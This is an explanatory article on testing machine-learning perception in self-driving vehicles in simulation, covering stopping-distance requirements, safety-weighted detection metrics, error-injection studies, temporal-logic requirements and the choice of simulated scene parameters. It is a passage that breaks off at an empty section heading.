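# Testing Machine-Learning Perception in Self-Driving Vehicles by Varying Simulated Environments, and What It Contributes to Safety Assurance

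## What perception testing in simulation is, and what assurance asks for

A self-driving vehicle has to work out from its sensors what is around it before it can decide what to do. Its perception system does this with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on large numbers of labelled examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers test these networks on real roads and in simulation, where a computer generates the scene and the engineers can change it at will, for example by moving a parked car half a metre to the left or lowering the sun. If the network then misses the car, they have found a failure. Assurance is the work of answering the much larger question of whether the vehicle is safe enough to carry people.

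An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human for as long as the system is engaged. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose system is under test. Each ADS is built for a limited operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its developer intends it to drive. An ODD might be dry motorways by day, or the streets of one city at any hour. The ODD sets the bounds of testing. A failure in snow matters less if the ODD excludes snow, although the vehicle then needs a reliable way to detect that it has started to snow.

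### From a camera image to the brakes

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) divides an ADS into components for perception, planning and control. An example of how they connect is an ego vehicle travelling at 48 km/h (30 mph) on a straight road with a stationary car in its lane.

The camera delivers a frame, a grid of pixel values. A neural network converts the grid into a list of candidate objects, each with a box around it, a class ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards the candidates that score below a threshold and merges the rest with earlier frames and with radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the result a world model, which is typically a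 list of the road users nearby. The planner uses this list to compute a path and a speed, and the control component turns those into brake pressure. In this design the planner has no access to the image, so if the stopped car is missing from the list, the planner computes a path as if the car were not there.

Hoss and colleagues sort errors in the list into three types: existence, state and classification. An existence error is a missed object or a ghost object. A ghost object can make a vehicle brake hard for nothing, which may cause another vehicle to hit it from behind. A state error places a stopped car ten metres too far away or reports that it is moving. A classification error labels a pedestrian as a cyclist.

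Timing matters as much as correctness. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge detection of a stop sign by whether it comes early enough to stop, and the same arithmetic fits a stopped car. The stopping distance in metres is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking begins, the second the distance covered while braking. At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction, dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) gives about 26 metres and wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$) about 51. So the stopped car has to be on the list, with enough confidence, before the gap shrinks to 26 metres, and in the wet before it shrinks to 51. This is awkward, because Vassilev and colleagues also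 found that detection got worse with distance, and that fog and a low sun hurt it most. They worked mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, with general-purpose detectors that nobody had tuned for driving, so the direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to a production vehicle than their size.

Some newer vehicles have no list to inspect. The chip maker NVIDIA's safety report describes a move from separate components to "end-to-end" driving, in which one large model takes in sensor data and puts out a trajectory. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, directly in the self-driving vehicle's path, and comparing each model's planned trajectory with and without the object. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images,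 but the planned trajectories changed little and in most cases ran into the object. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, where 62% of the plans were still unsafe. Two of the models also write out their reasoning. When the object was a pedestrian, this text usually identified the hazard, but the plan mostly failed to avoid it. These figures are not collision rates, because the test scored a single four-second plan and a moving vehicle would replan many times, but they do show that a good detection score doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will brake.

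### Why there is no specification to test against

Conventional vehicle software starts from a written requirement. An engineer can state what pressure a brake controller must deliver and within how many milliseconds, then check the code against that requirement. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, rests on the assumption that such requirements are complete. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the equivalent requirement would be for recognising a pedestrian. Rules can cover the easy cases, but not someone on crutches, in a costume, or half hidden behind a van. Developers turned to machine learning because it lets them supply examples where they cannot supply a definition.

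Salay and Czarnecki argue that training examples cannot serve as a specification. A specification covers every input, including those nobody has seen yet, while a training set is finite, may not be representative, and tends to include few dangerous situations because those are rare. By their weighting, about half of the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262 still apply to a component with no specification. If a component has a specification but no human can interpret its inner workings, only about a quarter of the verification methods apply, but nearly all of the testing methods do. This partly explains why assurance of neural networks relies so heavily on testing. A test still needs a known right answer, and simulation helps provide one because whoever placed the car 30 metres ahead knows that it is there.

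The absence of a specification matters more because a network's success on one scene does not reliably imply success on a similar one. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that shifting an image by a single pixel, a change no person would notice, fooled the image classifiers of the day about 30% of the time. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in state-of-the-art models, which had been trained on much larger datasets. The two percentages measure different things and cannot be compared directly, but the later result shows that scale had not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss also demonstrated a method that reduced the rate to below 5% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. None of these networks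 was a driving system, and a detector that processes thirty frames of the same car each second has many more chances to recognize it than a classifier given one photograph.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) distinguish this lack of robustness to small changes from a lack of generalisation, which is poor performance on things unlike the training data. More data can help with generalisation, but they suspect that part of the lack of robustness is built into the networks' architecture and is harder to remove by training. A tester therefore can't assume that a network that passes at 30 metres and at 31 metres will also pass at 30.5 metres.

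### Scenarios, parameters, and two ways to run a test

A scenario is a scene and how it unfolds over time. For example, the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car while the sun is low. An environment parameter is any quantity of the simulated scene that a tester can set, such as the distance to the stopped car, its lateral position (how far left or right it stands on the road) or the height of the sun. "Approach to a stopped car" covers endless situations until the tester gives every parameter a value, which produces one concrete test.

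A tester can run that test open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing, the sequence of events is fixed in advance, so the perception system's output has no effect on the next frame. The tester compares that output with the ground truth. This method requires few resources, and Hoss and colleagues point out that it lets a team run each new version of the software on the same recorded sensor data. In closed-loop testing, the perception output goes to the planner and the brakes, the simulated vehicle slows or fails to slow, and the next frame depends on what the vehicle did.

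Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. Suppose the network misses the stopped car in one frame out of ten. An open-loop test records a 10% miss rate regardless of when the misses occur. In a closed-loop test, misses scattered over the approach may make no difference because the tracking software fills in the gaps, but the same number concentrated between 35 and 20 metres from the car causes a collision.

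### Falsification, verification, estimation and assurance

People who loosely call a system "tested" or "proven safe" conflate four activities with quite different results. The stopped car can illustrate all four, with the single requirement that the ego vehicle must stop without touching it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides a compact notation, in which $x$ is one choice of everything the tester can vary, $f(x)$ is the resulting simulated run, and $\psi$ is the requirement.

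Falsification is the search for a single $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$, meaning a run that breaks the requirement. Suppose the search finds a run where the sun is four degrees above the horizon and the stopped car is 40 centimetres left of the lane centre. The car first appears on the list at 19 metres, but the vehicle needed 26 metres, so it hits the car. This counterexample establishes that the failure exists, at least in the simulator, but does not show how common it is or what other failures exist. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

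Verification, in the strict sense, is a proof that no such $x$ exists, meaning that $f(x) \in \psi$ for every distance, sun height and position within the stated ranges. (Engineers also use the word more weakly, for any check of a product against its requirements.) Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have proved some properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Testers therefore treat them as black boxes, setting the inputs and observing the outputs without reasoning about what happens in between. A million passed runs with the stopped car would raise confidence but would not be a proof, because a network can behave differently between one test point and the next.

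Estimation puts a number on the failures:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that passes, and the average is over $x$ drawn according to how often each situation occurs in the real world. Suppose a low sun and an off-centre car coincide in one approach out of 10,000, and the vehicle fails in a fifth of those. The failure rate from this cause is then one in 50,000 approaches. The same network would have a different rate in northern Scotland, where the winter sun stays low all day. The estimate can therefore only be as accurate as the real-world frequencies used to calculate it, which are a separate piece of evidence from the test runs.

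Assurance means justifying the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", and a simulator cannot compute which risks are unreasonable. For the stopped car, somebody has to justify tolerating one failure in 50,000 approaches at that speed. They also have to show that a simulated low sun affects the camera as a real one does, and that nobody has overlooked a more common way of hitting a stopped car. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that the safety arguments they reviewed lacked a step connecting safety requirements for the whole vehicle ("do not hit the car") to evidence about the network as a component ("detects 99% of cars").

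Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe if they find no failure after adequate exploration, or if the failure probability falls below an acceptable threshold. That is a fair description of practice, but neither falsification nor estimation can determine how much exploration is adequate or what failure probability is acceptable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also holds that validating a complete ODD is impossible because the data have too many dimensions. If that is right, every assurance argument for a perception system has to include some reasoning about untested situations.

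### Why developers simulate

Many important driving situations are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out in front of a prototype, and a mature system may drive a very long way between failures. Simulation also lets testers repeat a scene exactly while changing only one thing, such as the position of the sun, which moves between runs on a real road. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis in several American cities, says its system has driven nearly 200 million miles on roads without a human driver and billions in virtual worlds. In February it announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces simulated camera and lidar data together and lets engineers set the time of day, the weather and the placement of other road users. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way. Bloomberg's *Waymo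 Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the purpose is training on such cases. Waymo's announcement also mentions a more rigorous safety benchmark, but gives no figures on how closely the generated data match what real sensors would record. Some driving simulators don't test perception. The General Motors simulator described in AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* puts volunteers in a real car surrounded by screens and mainly measures how they respond.

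### The order of the work

A team begins with a hazard, such as hitting a stopped car, and turns it into a requirement that a perception system can pass or fail. It then decides which parameters to vary, over what range and how finely. It can test every combination of two or three parameters, as in a simple emergency-braking system, but needs a search algorithm when there are dozens. Because simulated images differ from real ones, the team then has to find out whether the failures also occur on the road, and how often. It can repair some failures by retraining, but can avoid others only by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The team puts its findings into a safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and has to say there how much of the claim rests on simulated scenes.

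## Turning a hazard into a requirement on perception

"Do not hit a stopped car" is a requirement on the whole vehicle. On its own, it isn't enough to judge the perception system, which doesn't control the brakes. Before running simulations, a tester has to decide at what distance the stopped car must first appear on the system's object list, how accurately the system must locate it, and how long it may then drop off the list. Otherwise the tester can't tell which of the thousands of misses and position errors in simulation are failures.

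*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes the usual process. Engineers list the hazards for an ODD, derive safety goals from each hazard, and build driving scenarios to test each goal. The vehicle passes a scenario if it never comes within a set distance of any other object. Deriving numerical requirements for the perception system is harder. According to the paper, experts in practice set these numbers conservatively, from experience, and use the same ones in all driving conditions. For a stopped car in the lane, though, most of the calculation needs only school physics.

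### A detection range from the stopping distance

The stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use is handier here with the speed $v$ in metres per second and the deceleration $a$ in place of the friction. The delay $t$ runs from the car's appearance on the list to the start of braking, and in that time the vehicle covers $vt$. It then slows evenly from $v$ to zero, which takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2a)$. The total is

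$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33 metres, so the car ahead must be on the list by the time it is 43 metres away. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the required range becomes 60 metres. Both braking values are assumptions, and the range is sensitive to them. The friction coefficient of 0.25 that Vassilev and colleagues used for wet asphalt allows a deceleration of about 2.4 m/s², which increases the range to 93 metres. Whoever writes the requirement therefore has to decide first what the worst road surface in the ODD is.

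Tracking software often waits for a detection to repeat before it adds an object to the list, to filter out false detections. Waiting for three frames at ten frames per second takes 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 6 metres at this speed. The network must therefore detect the car from 49 metres in the dry and 66 in the wet. If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² but starts 6 metres too late, it hits the stopped car at 8.5 m/s, about 30 km/h.

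Errors in the reported distance also use up the margin. Suppose every distance comes out 10% too long, and the planner brakes at the last moment, when the reported gap is 43 metres. The true gap is 39 metres, and the vehicle hits the car at about 7 m/s. If every distance comes out 10% too short, the vehicle stops nearly five metres early, without a collision. (A real planner would keep replanning and brake harder as the gap closed, if any grip remained.) If the tester allows the system to place the car up to 2 metres too far away, the required range must increase by 2 metres.

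A usable requirement for the dry road might then be that, at speeds up to 20 m/s, the system must detect a stationary car in the ego lane from 51 metres, keep it on the list from 45 metres until the vehicle has stopped, and never place it more than 2 metres beyond its true position. The requirement also needs a limit on ghost objects, since a system that reports a car everywhere would satisfy the conditions above. SMIRK, an openly documented emergency-braking system for pedestrians, has requirements of this kind.

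Standards give limited help here. Hoss and colleagues found that the draft of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, required evidence on at least the rates of missed and ghost objects and let the manufacturer choose any further metrics. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping was more concrete, setting a minimum field of view and calling for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near its edges.

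### Why average accuracy is the wrong score

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. A common variant is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a public driving dataset, which combines mAP with errors in box properties such as position, size and heading.

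Both scores count every object equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Recall also doesn't measure whether misses are consecutive. At ten frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 metres during ten consecutive missed frames.

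In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for the highest perception score a run can have and still end in a crash. They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator, writing errors directly into the object list. The search begins by deleting one vehicle from the list for the whole run. If this causes a collision, the algorithm shortens the deletion from both ends, halving the interval each time, until it finds the shortest deletion that still causes one. It then puts detections back at random, adds small errors of position and heading, and keeps each change that raises the score while the planner still crashes.

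In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the search ended with a sequence in which the ego vehicle collided despite only one missed detection against 389 correct ones. Position errors averaged 6 centimetres, heading errors averaged about two degrees, and the NDS was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the scores that BEVFusion, a strong camera-and-lidar detector, achieved on nuScenes scenes. Causing a crash was harder in the simple task of following a car, where the crashing sequence with the highest NDS had 148 missed detections and scored 0.81.

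A search algorithm produced these errors, not a network looking at a scene, so the result is weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen. Sadeghi and colleagues also found that small random changes to an error sequence usually removed the collision. But the sequences were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, and the team had already tuned its driving system until 100 random samples from that model in each scenario produced no collisions. A high average score and 100 collision-free runs therefore did not rule out a crash with almost perfect perception.

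### Scores that weight errors by consequence

One remedy is to keep a score but penalize dangerous errors more heavily. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score each reported box on two requirements. Seen from the ego vehicle, the box must cover the whole object, and its near side must not lie farther away than the object's near side. A truck reported 10% too close loses nothing on the distance part of the score, while one reported 10% too far drops to about 0.91. They average this score with NDS and call the result NDS-USC.

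To find out whether the change matters, Liao and colleagues compared scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The correlation (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation) was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC, which is a good reason to prefer NDS-USC when choosing between detectors. But the correlation is across whole models, and it provides no threshold for passing or failing a single approach to a stopped car. They also acknowledge that once a box satisfies both demands, making it larger doesn't lower its coverage score. Their second measure, EC-IoU, returns to ordinary overlap between the two boxes but gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the ego vehicle.

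Kaul and colleagues express the cost of an error in physical units instead. For a missed object they ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake if it noticed the object now. With a stationary object at distance $R$, this is the stopping-distance equation solved for the deceleration:

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - vt)}$$

If a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s misses a stopped car 80 metres ahead, it would need to brake at 2.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, given the paper's assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The required braking rises to 5.9 m/s² at 40 metres, and at 25 metres it exceeds 10 m/s², the assumed physical limit. The score is the hardest braking required at any point during the miss. A tester can set the failure threshold at the maximum braking the ODD allows, which is much easier to defend than a threshold on mAP.

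One score for ghost objects multiplies the average braking demand by the time the ghost persists. In one nuScenes recording, a ghost stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a vehicle driving at about 8 m/s for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the total was 7.2 m/s of lost speed, nearly the vehicle's entire speed. Another score measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear, since swerving sometimes takes less effort than braking. It ignores lanes and road edges, so the swerve it assumes could lead into a wall.

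Across two public datasets, 65% to 93% of the perception errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. Those percentages depend on the thresholds, but a tester who logs every error as a failure will probably spend most of the time on harmless ones.

Other scores include more factors. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, weight each object by its speed, orientation, distance, size and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error about the lane can change which objects matter. It cautions that the metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. One objection to all of these scores is that the effect of a perception error depends on the planner. One planner may cope well with ghosts and badly with misclassified objects, while another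 does the opposite, so any score computed without the planner rests on an assumption about how the planner handles errors.

### Feeding errors to the planner

Alternatively, testers can corrupt the object list, pass it to the planner, and see whether the vehicle crashes. This takes little compute because it needs no rendered images.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, measured the errors of a real system and reproduced them in simulation with what they call a perception error model. If $W$ is the true list of objects and $E$ the error, the model takes in $W$ and gives the planner $W + E$. To fit it, they replayed the 1,000 twenty-second scenes of nuScenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its output with the human labels. They divided the surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility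 for partly hidden objects. Each resulting cell has its own probabilities that a detected object stays detected in the next step and that a missed object stays missed, and its own spread of errors in distance and bearing.

The step-to-step probabilities let the model reproduce misses that come in clumps. If a detector detects the car in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, a miss lasts 1.1 frames on average. If a missed car has a 90% chance of staying missed in the next frame, a miss lasts ten frames on average, and the detection rate can still be 90%.

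They then ran Apollo's planner in a simulator with three such models: front camera only, lidar only, and camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the ego vehicle came within one metre of the other road user, which they treat as equivalent to a collision.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
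|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place. When Piazzoni and colleagues matched reported objects to real ones, they accepted any pair up to 10 metres apart, so a pedestrian reported on the far pavement could count as detected. This system would therefore have met a requirement written as a detection rate. The results come from one old release of Apollo with one set of cameras, so they don't show that cameras in general are unsafe.

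The method can reproduce only errors that somebody has modelled. This model never produces ghost objects, because it computes errors only for objects that exist. Piazzoni and colleagues add that it can represent rain, fog or night only if the recorded data contain them. Establishing that the model makes the vehicle behave as the real perception system would requires physical tests.

Testers can also inject errors without measuring any first, to learn what kinds of error the planner tolerates. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle had to find a gap between five crossing cars. They use "hallucination" for any false perception, including a missing car. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six types of error, injected at probabilities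 from 1% to 50%. Without injection, about one run in a hundred ended in a collision. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall, but the effect varied a good deal by error type.

| Injected error | Multiplied the odds of collision by |
|---|---|
| A crossing car missing from the list | 5.20 |
| A blind sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
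| A ghost car | 2.23 |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Distances to the junction wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Many of the errors did no measurable harm. At a 5% injection probability, the odds of collision were the same as with no injection. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference to the odds, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them. The longest tolerable delay for this planner at this junction therefore lies between those two figures, and a perception requirement can use it as a limit.

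Nascimento and colleagues also report that injecting errors reduced the average closest distance to another car from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The errors are unlikely to explain this drop. In the runs labelled "permanent", a single draw at the start decided whether any error occurred, and with the probabilities they used, roughly four in five of those runs had none. Yet the average in that group fell by 1.73 metres. For the affected fifth to account for this, those runs would have had to come more than 9 metres closer on average, which is more than the original 8.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection. The collision result is more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the error probability. They were unchanged at 5% and 8.5 times higher at 50%.

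Singh and colleagues propose turning such experiments into requirements. For each scenario, the tester looks for the boundary between error sequences that the vehicle survives and those that it doesn't, and sets the requirement just inside that boundary. With several objects, several attributes each and an error at every time step, the number of possible sequences is enormous. To reduce it, they suggest considering only objects that could collide with the vehicle, using a bare motion simulator without sensors, and perturbing one quantity at a time. They give no results. Perturbing one quantity at a time looks risky in light of the left-turn crash, which was caused by a single missed detection combined with a few centimetres of position error. Testing each error alone would probably have overestimated how much error the vehicle could survive.

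### Writing the requirement as a formula

A computer that runs thousands of simulations needs the requirement in a form it can evaluate. Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. "Always, from 0 to 4 seconds, the distance to the stopped car is above zero" becomes

$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,4]}\,(d > 0)$$

where the box means "always". A diamond, $\Diamond$, means "at some time", and the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" are available too. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used this logic in their study of an emergency-braking system.

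Besides being true or false, each formula has a robustness value, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For $d > 0$ at one instant, the value is $d$. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because a violation at any moment breaks the requirement, and "at some time" takes the maximum. In two example approaches at 20 m/s, with the same 0.5-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² as before, the car enters the list at 48 metres in one and at 42 metres in the other.

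| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed at 48 m: distance (m) | 48.0 | 28.8 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Listed at 42 m: distance (m) | 42.0 | 22.8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The distance can be negative only if the simulator lets the vehicles overlap and records by how much. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly define each driving rule as a number that falls below zero when the vehicle breaks the rule. Unlike a pass or fail result, a value of 0.3 identifies a run as a near miss, which helps a search algorithm choose what to test next.

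The requirement on perception can take the same form. Let $e$ be the reported distance minus the true one. "Whenever the car is closer than 45 metres, the system places it less than 2 metres too far away" is

$$\Box_{[0,4]}\,\big(d < 45 \rightarrow e < 2\big)$$

An "if … then" statement holds when its condition is false or its consequence is true, so its value at each moment is the larger of $d - 45$ and $2 - e$. Suppose that in the 48-metre approach the errors at the five steps are 5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 metres. At the first step the car is still more than 45 metres away, so the large error doesn't matter and the value is 3. The later values are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The robustness value of the run is the minimum, 0.5 metres.

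This number covers only the recorded steps, so it may miss a car that crosses the vehicle's path between two of them. It can also mix units. If a requirement combines a distance in metres with a confidence score between 0 and 1, the minimum will nearly always come from the confidence score, and a search will ignore the distance. The tester has to rescale the quantities first, and choosing the scale means judging which violation is worse.

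### Signs that the requirement is wrong

A tester can evaluate both the vehicle formula and the perception formula on every closed-loop run and compare the results. If they mostly agree, the perception requirement is a good indicator of whether the vehicle meets its own requirement.

If a system often fails a perception requirement without causing a collision, the requirement is probably too strict or covers objects that don't matter. For example, a system required to report every object within 100 metres would constantly fail by missing parked cars in side streets. The few dangerous failures would get lost among the others, and engineers who retrained the network on every failure would spend their effort on the wrong cases.

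Collisions without a recorded perception failure are worse. Either the requirement omits something the planner depends on, or the planner itself is at fault. A detection-rate requirement, for example, would not have covered the error in the pedestrian's position in the camera-only runs. To find out which explanation is right, the tester reruns the scenario with the true object list. If the vehicle still crashes, perception did not cause the collision. If it now stops, the tester compares the true list with the one perception produced, finds the quantity that differed, and adds a limit on it to the requirement.

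Loosening a requirement requires more caution than tightening one, because an error may be harmless only in the conditions tested. In the junction study, rotating all positions to the left had no significant effect on collisions at any angle, while a 25-degree rotation to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout, in which all traffic came from the left. The leftward error might well be the dangerous one at a junction where traffic comes from the right, so a limit relaxed based on these runs should apply only to junctions like the simulated one.

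## Choosing what to vary, over what range, and how densely

A driving simulator has hundreds of settings, and a requirement such as "on a dry road, detect a stationary car in the ego lane from 51 metres" has to hold for every combination of settings that the ODD allows. Testers can vary only some of these settings. If a failure depends on one they keep fixed, they may never find it, however many tests they run.

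### From the ODD to a list of parameters

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sorts the contents of an ODD into three groups. Scenery elements, such as lanes, junctions and the road surface, stay in one place. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles and light. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the ego vehicle. A first list for the stopped car, drawn from the three groups, might look like this.

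| Group | Parameter | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Distance to the stopped car | 5 to 75 m | Detection must start by 51 m in the dry, 68 m in the wet (both include 2 m for position error) |
| Dynamic | Lateral position of the stopped car | −1 to +1 m | Just past the lane edge on either side |
| Dynamic | Ego speed | 20 to 70 km/h | Speed limit in the ODD |
| Environmental | Sun height | 0 to 50° | Latitude and driving hours |
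| Environmental | Rainfall | 0 to 2.5 mm/h | ODD limited to light rain |
| Scenery | Road surface | Dry or wet asphalt | Road survey |

The wording of the ODD affects how much the team has to test. Under ISO 34503, a developer who names a general attribute also includes everything under it in the standard's taxonomy, so an ODD that includes "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts. The 2.5 mm/h limit in the table is the standard's example of how to narrow an ODD. Testing should also go past the limits, to find out whether the ADS detects that it has left its ODD and does not engage.

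ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), lists possible sources for the ranges, including traffic monitoring, accident and insurance data, maps and expert knowledge. These sources can give different ranges. For example, accident data will include cars stopped at odd angles after a collision, which ordinary traffic monitoring will rarely show.

Teams have to exclude combinations that are physically impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road or a high sun in a night scene, and combinations that are possible but outside the ODD. ISO 34503 gives the example of an ADS that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Teams can record such conditions in OpenODD, an exchange format for ODDs that the standards association ASAM (2025) released in April 2025.

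The simulator needs something it can run. Scenic, a programming language that came out of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a whole family of scenes in a few lines. Slightly simplified, the stopped car might be:

```
param map = localPath('straight_road.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

distance = Range(5, 75)         # metres ahead
lateral  = Range(-1, 1)         # metres to the right
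raining  = Uniform(True, False)
speed    = Range(20, 70)        # km/h

param sun_height = Range(0, 50), rain = raining, ego_speed = speed

ego = new Car
stopped = new Car offset by (lateral, distance)

require speed <= 40 or not raining
```

Each run of the program draws one value from every range and produces one concrete scene. The last line discards any draw that combines rain with a speed above 40 km/h. The program draws rain half the time, but this rule discards 60% of the rainy draws, so only 29% of the remaining scenes are rainy. A team that wants half its tests in the rain can draw the weather first and then a speed allowed in that weather.

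### What distance, position and light do to the image

The network only receives pixels, so the effect of a parameter depends on how it changes them. In a simple camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears $fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. With $f = 1000$ and a car 1.8 metres wide, this gives:

| Distance | Width in the image | Change if the car is 1 m farther away | Shift if it is 10 cm to the side |
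|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 180 pixels | −16 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 25 m | 72 pixels | −2.8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 50 m | 36 pixels | −0.7 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 75 m | 24 pixels | −0.3 pixels | 1.3 pixels |

A one-metre change in distance therefore alters the image much more when the car is close than when it is far away. Tests spaced evenly in metres produce near images that differ greatly from one test to the next, and many far images that are almost identical. Spacing the tests evenly in $1/Z$ would make the image change by a similar amount each time, but would leave few tests between 51 and 68 metres, where the requirement starts to apply and the car is small enough to miss. For this requirement, even spacing in metres with a few extra tests at close range is probably better.

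Changing the car's lateral position moves it across the image, changes what is behind it, and slightly changes the angle from which the camera sees it. A car one metre to the side is about 6 degrees off the camera's axis at 10 metres, enough to bring some of its side into view, but only about 1 degree off at 50 metres. At 50 metres, one pixel covers 5 centimetres. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift can noticeably change what a network computes, so steps of 20 centimetres, or four pixels, may well miss a failure.

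Lighting changes more of the image than the other two. A lower sun lengthens shadows, so a car 1.5 metres high casts a 1.5-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 17-metre shadow when it is at 5 degrees. If the sun is in front of the camera, the back of the stopped car is in shade and glare may wash out its outline, whereas a sun at the same height behind the camera lights the car up. The list should therefore include the sun's direction as well as its height.

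Many of these effects depend on each other. A dark car is easy to see against a pale dry road and harder to see against a wet one, unless the wet road is reflecting a low sun. A van that hides half of the stopped car from one lateral position may hide none of it from another. In fog, the fraction of contrast that remains at distance $d$ is roughly $e^{-3d/V}$, where $V$ is the visibility. With 150 metres of visibility, a car keeps 61% of its contrast at 25 metres but only 37% at 50, so the effect of fog grows with distance. Varying one parameter at a time from a sunny baseline would miss these interactions.

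### Changing the scene or changing the picture

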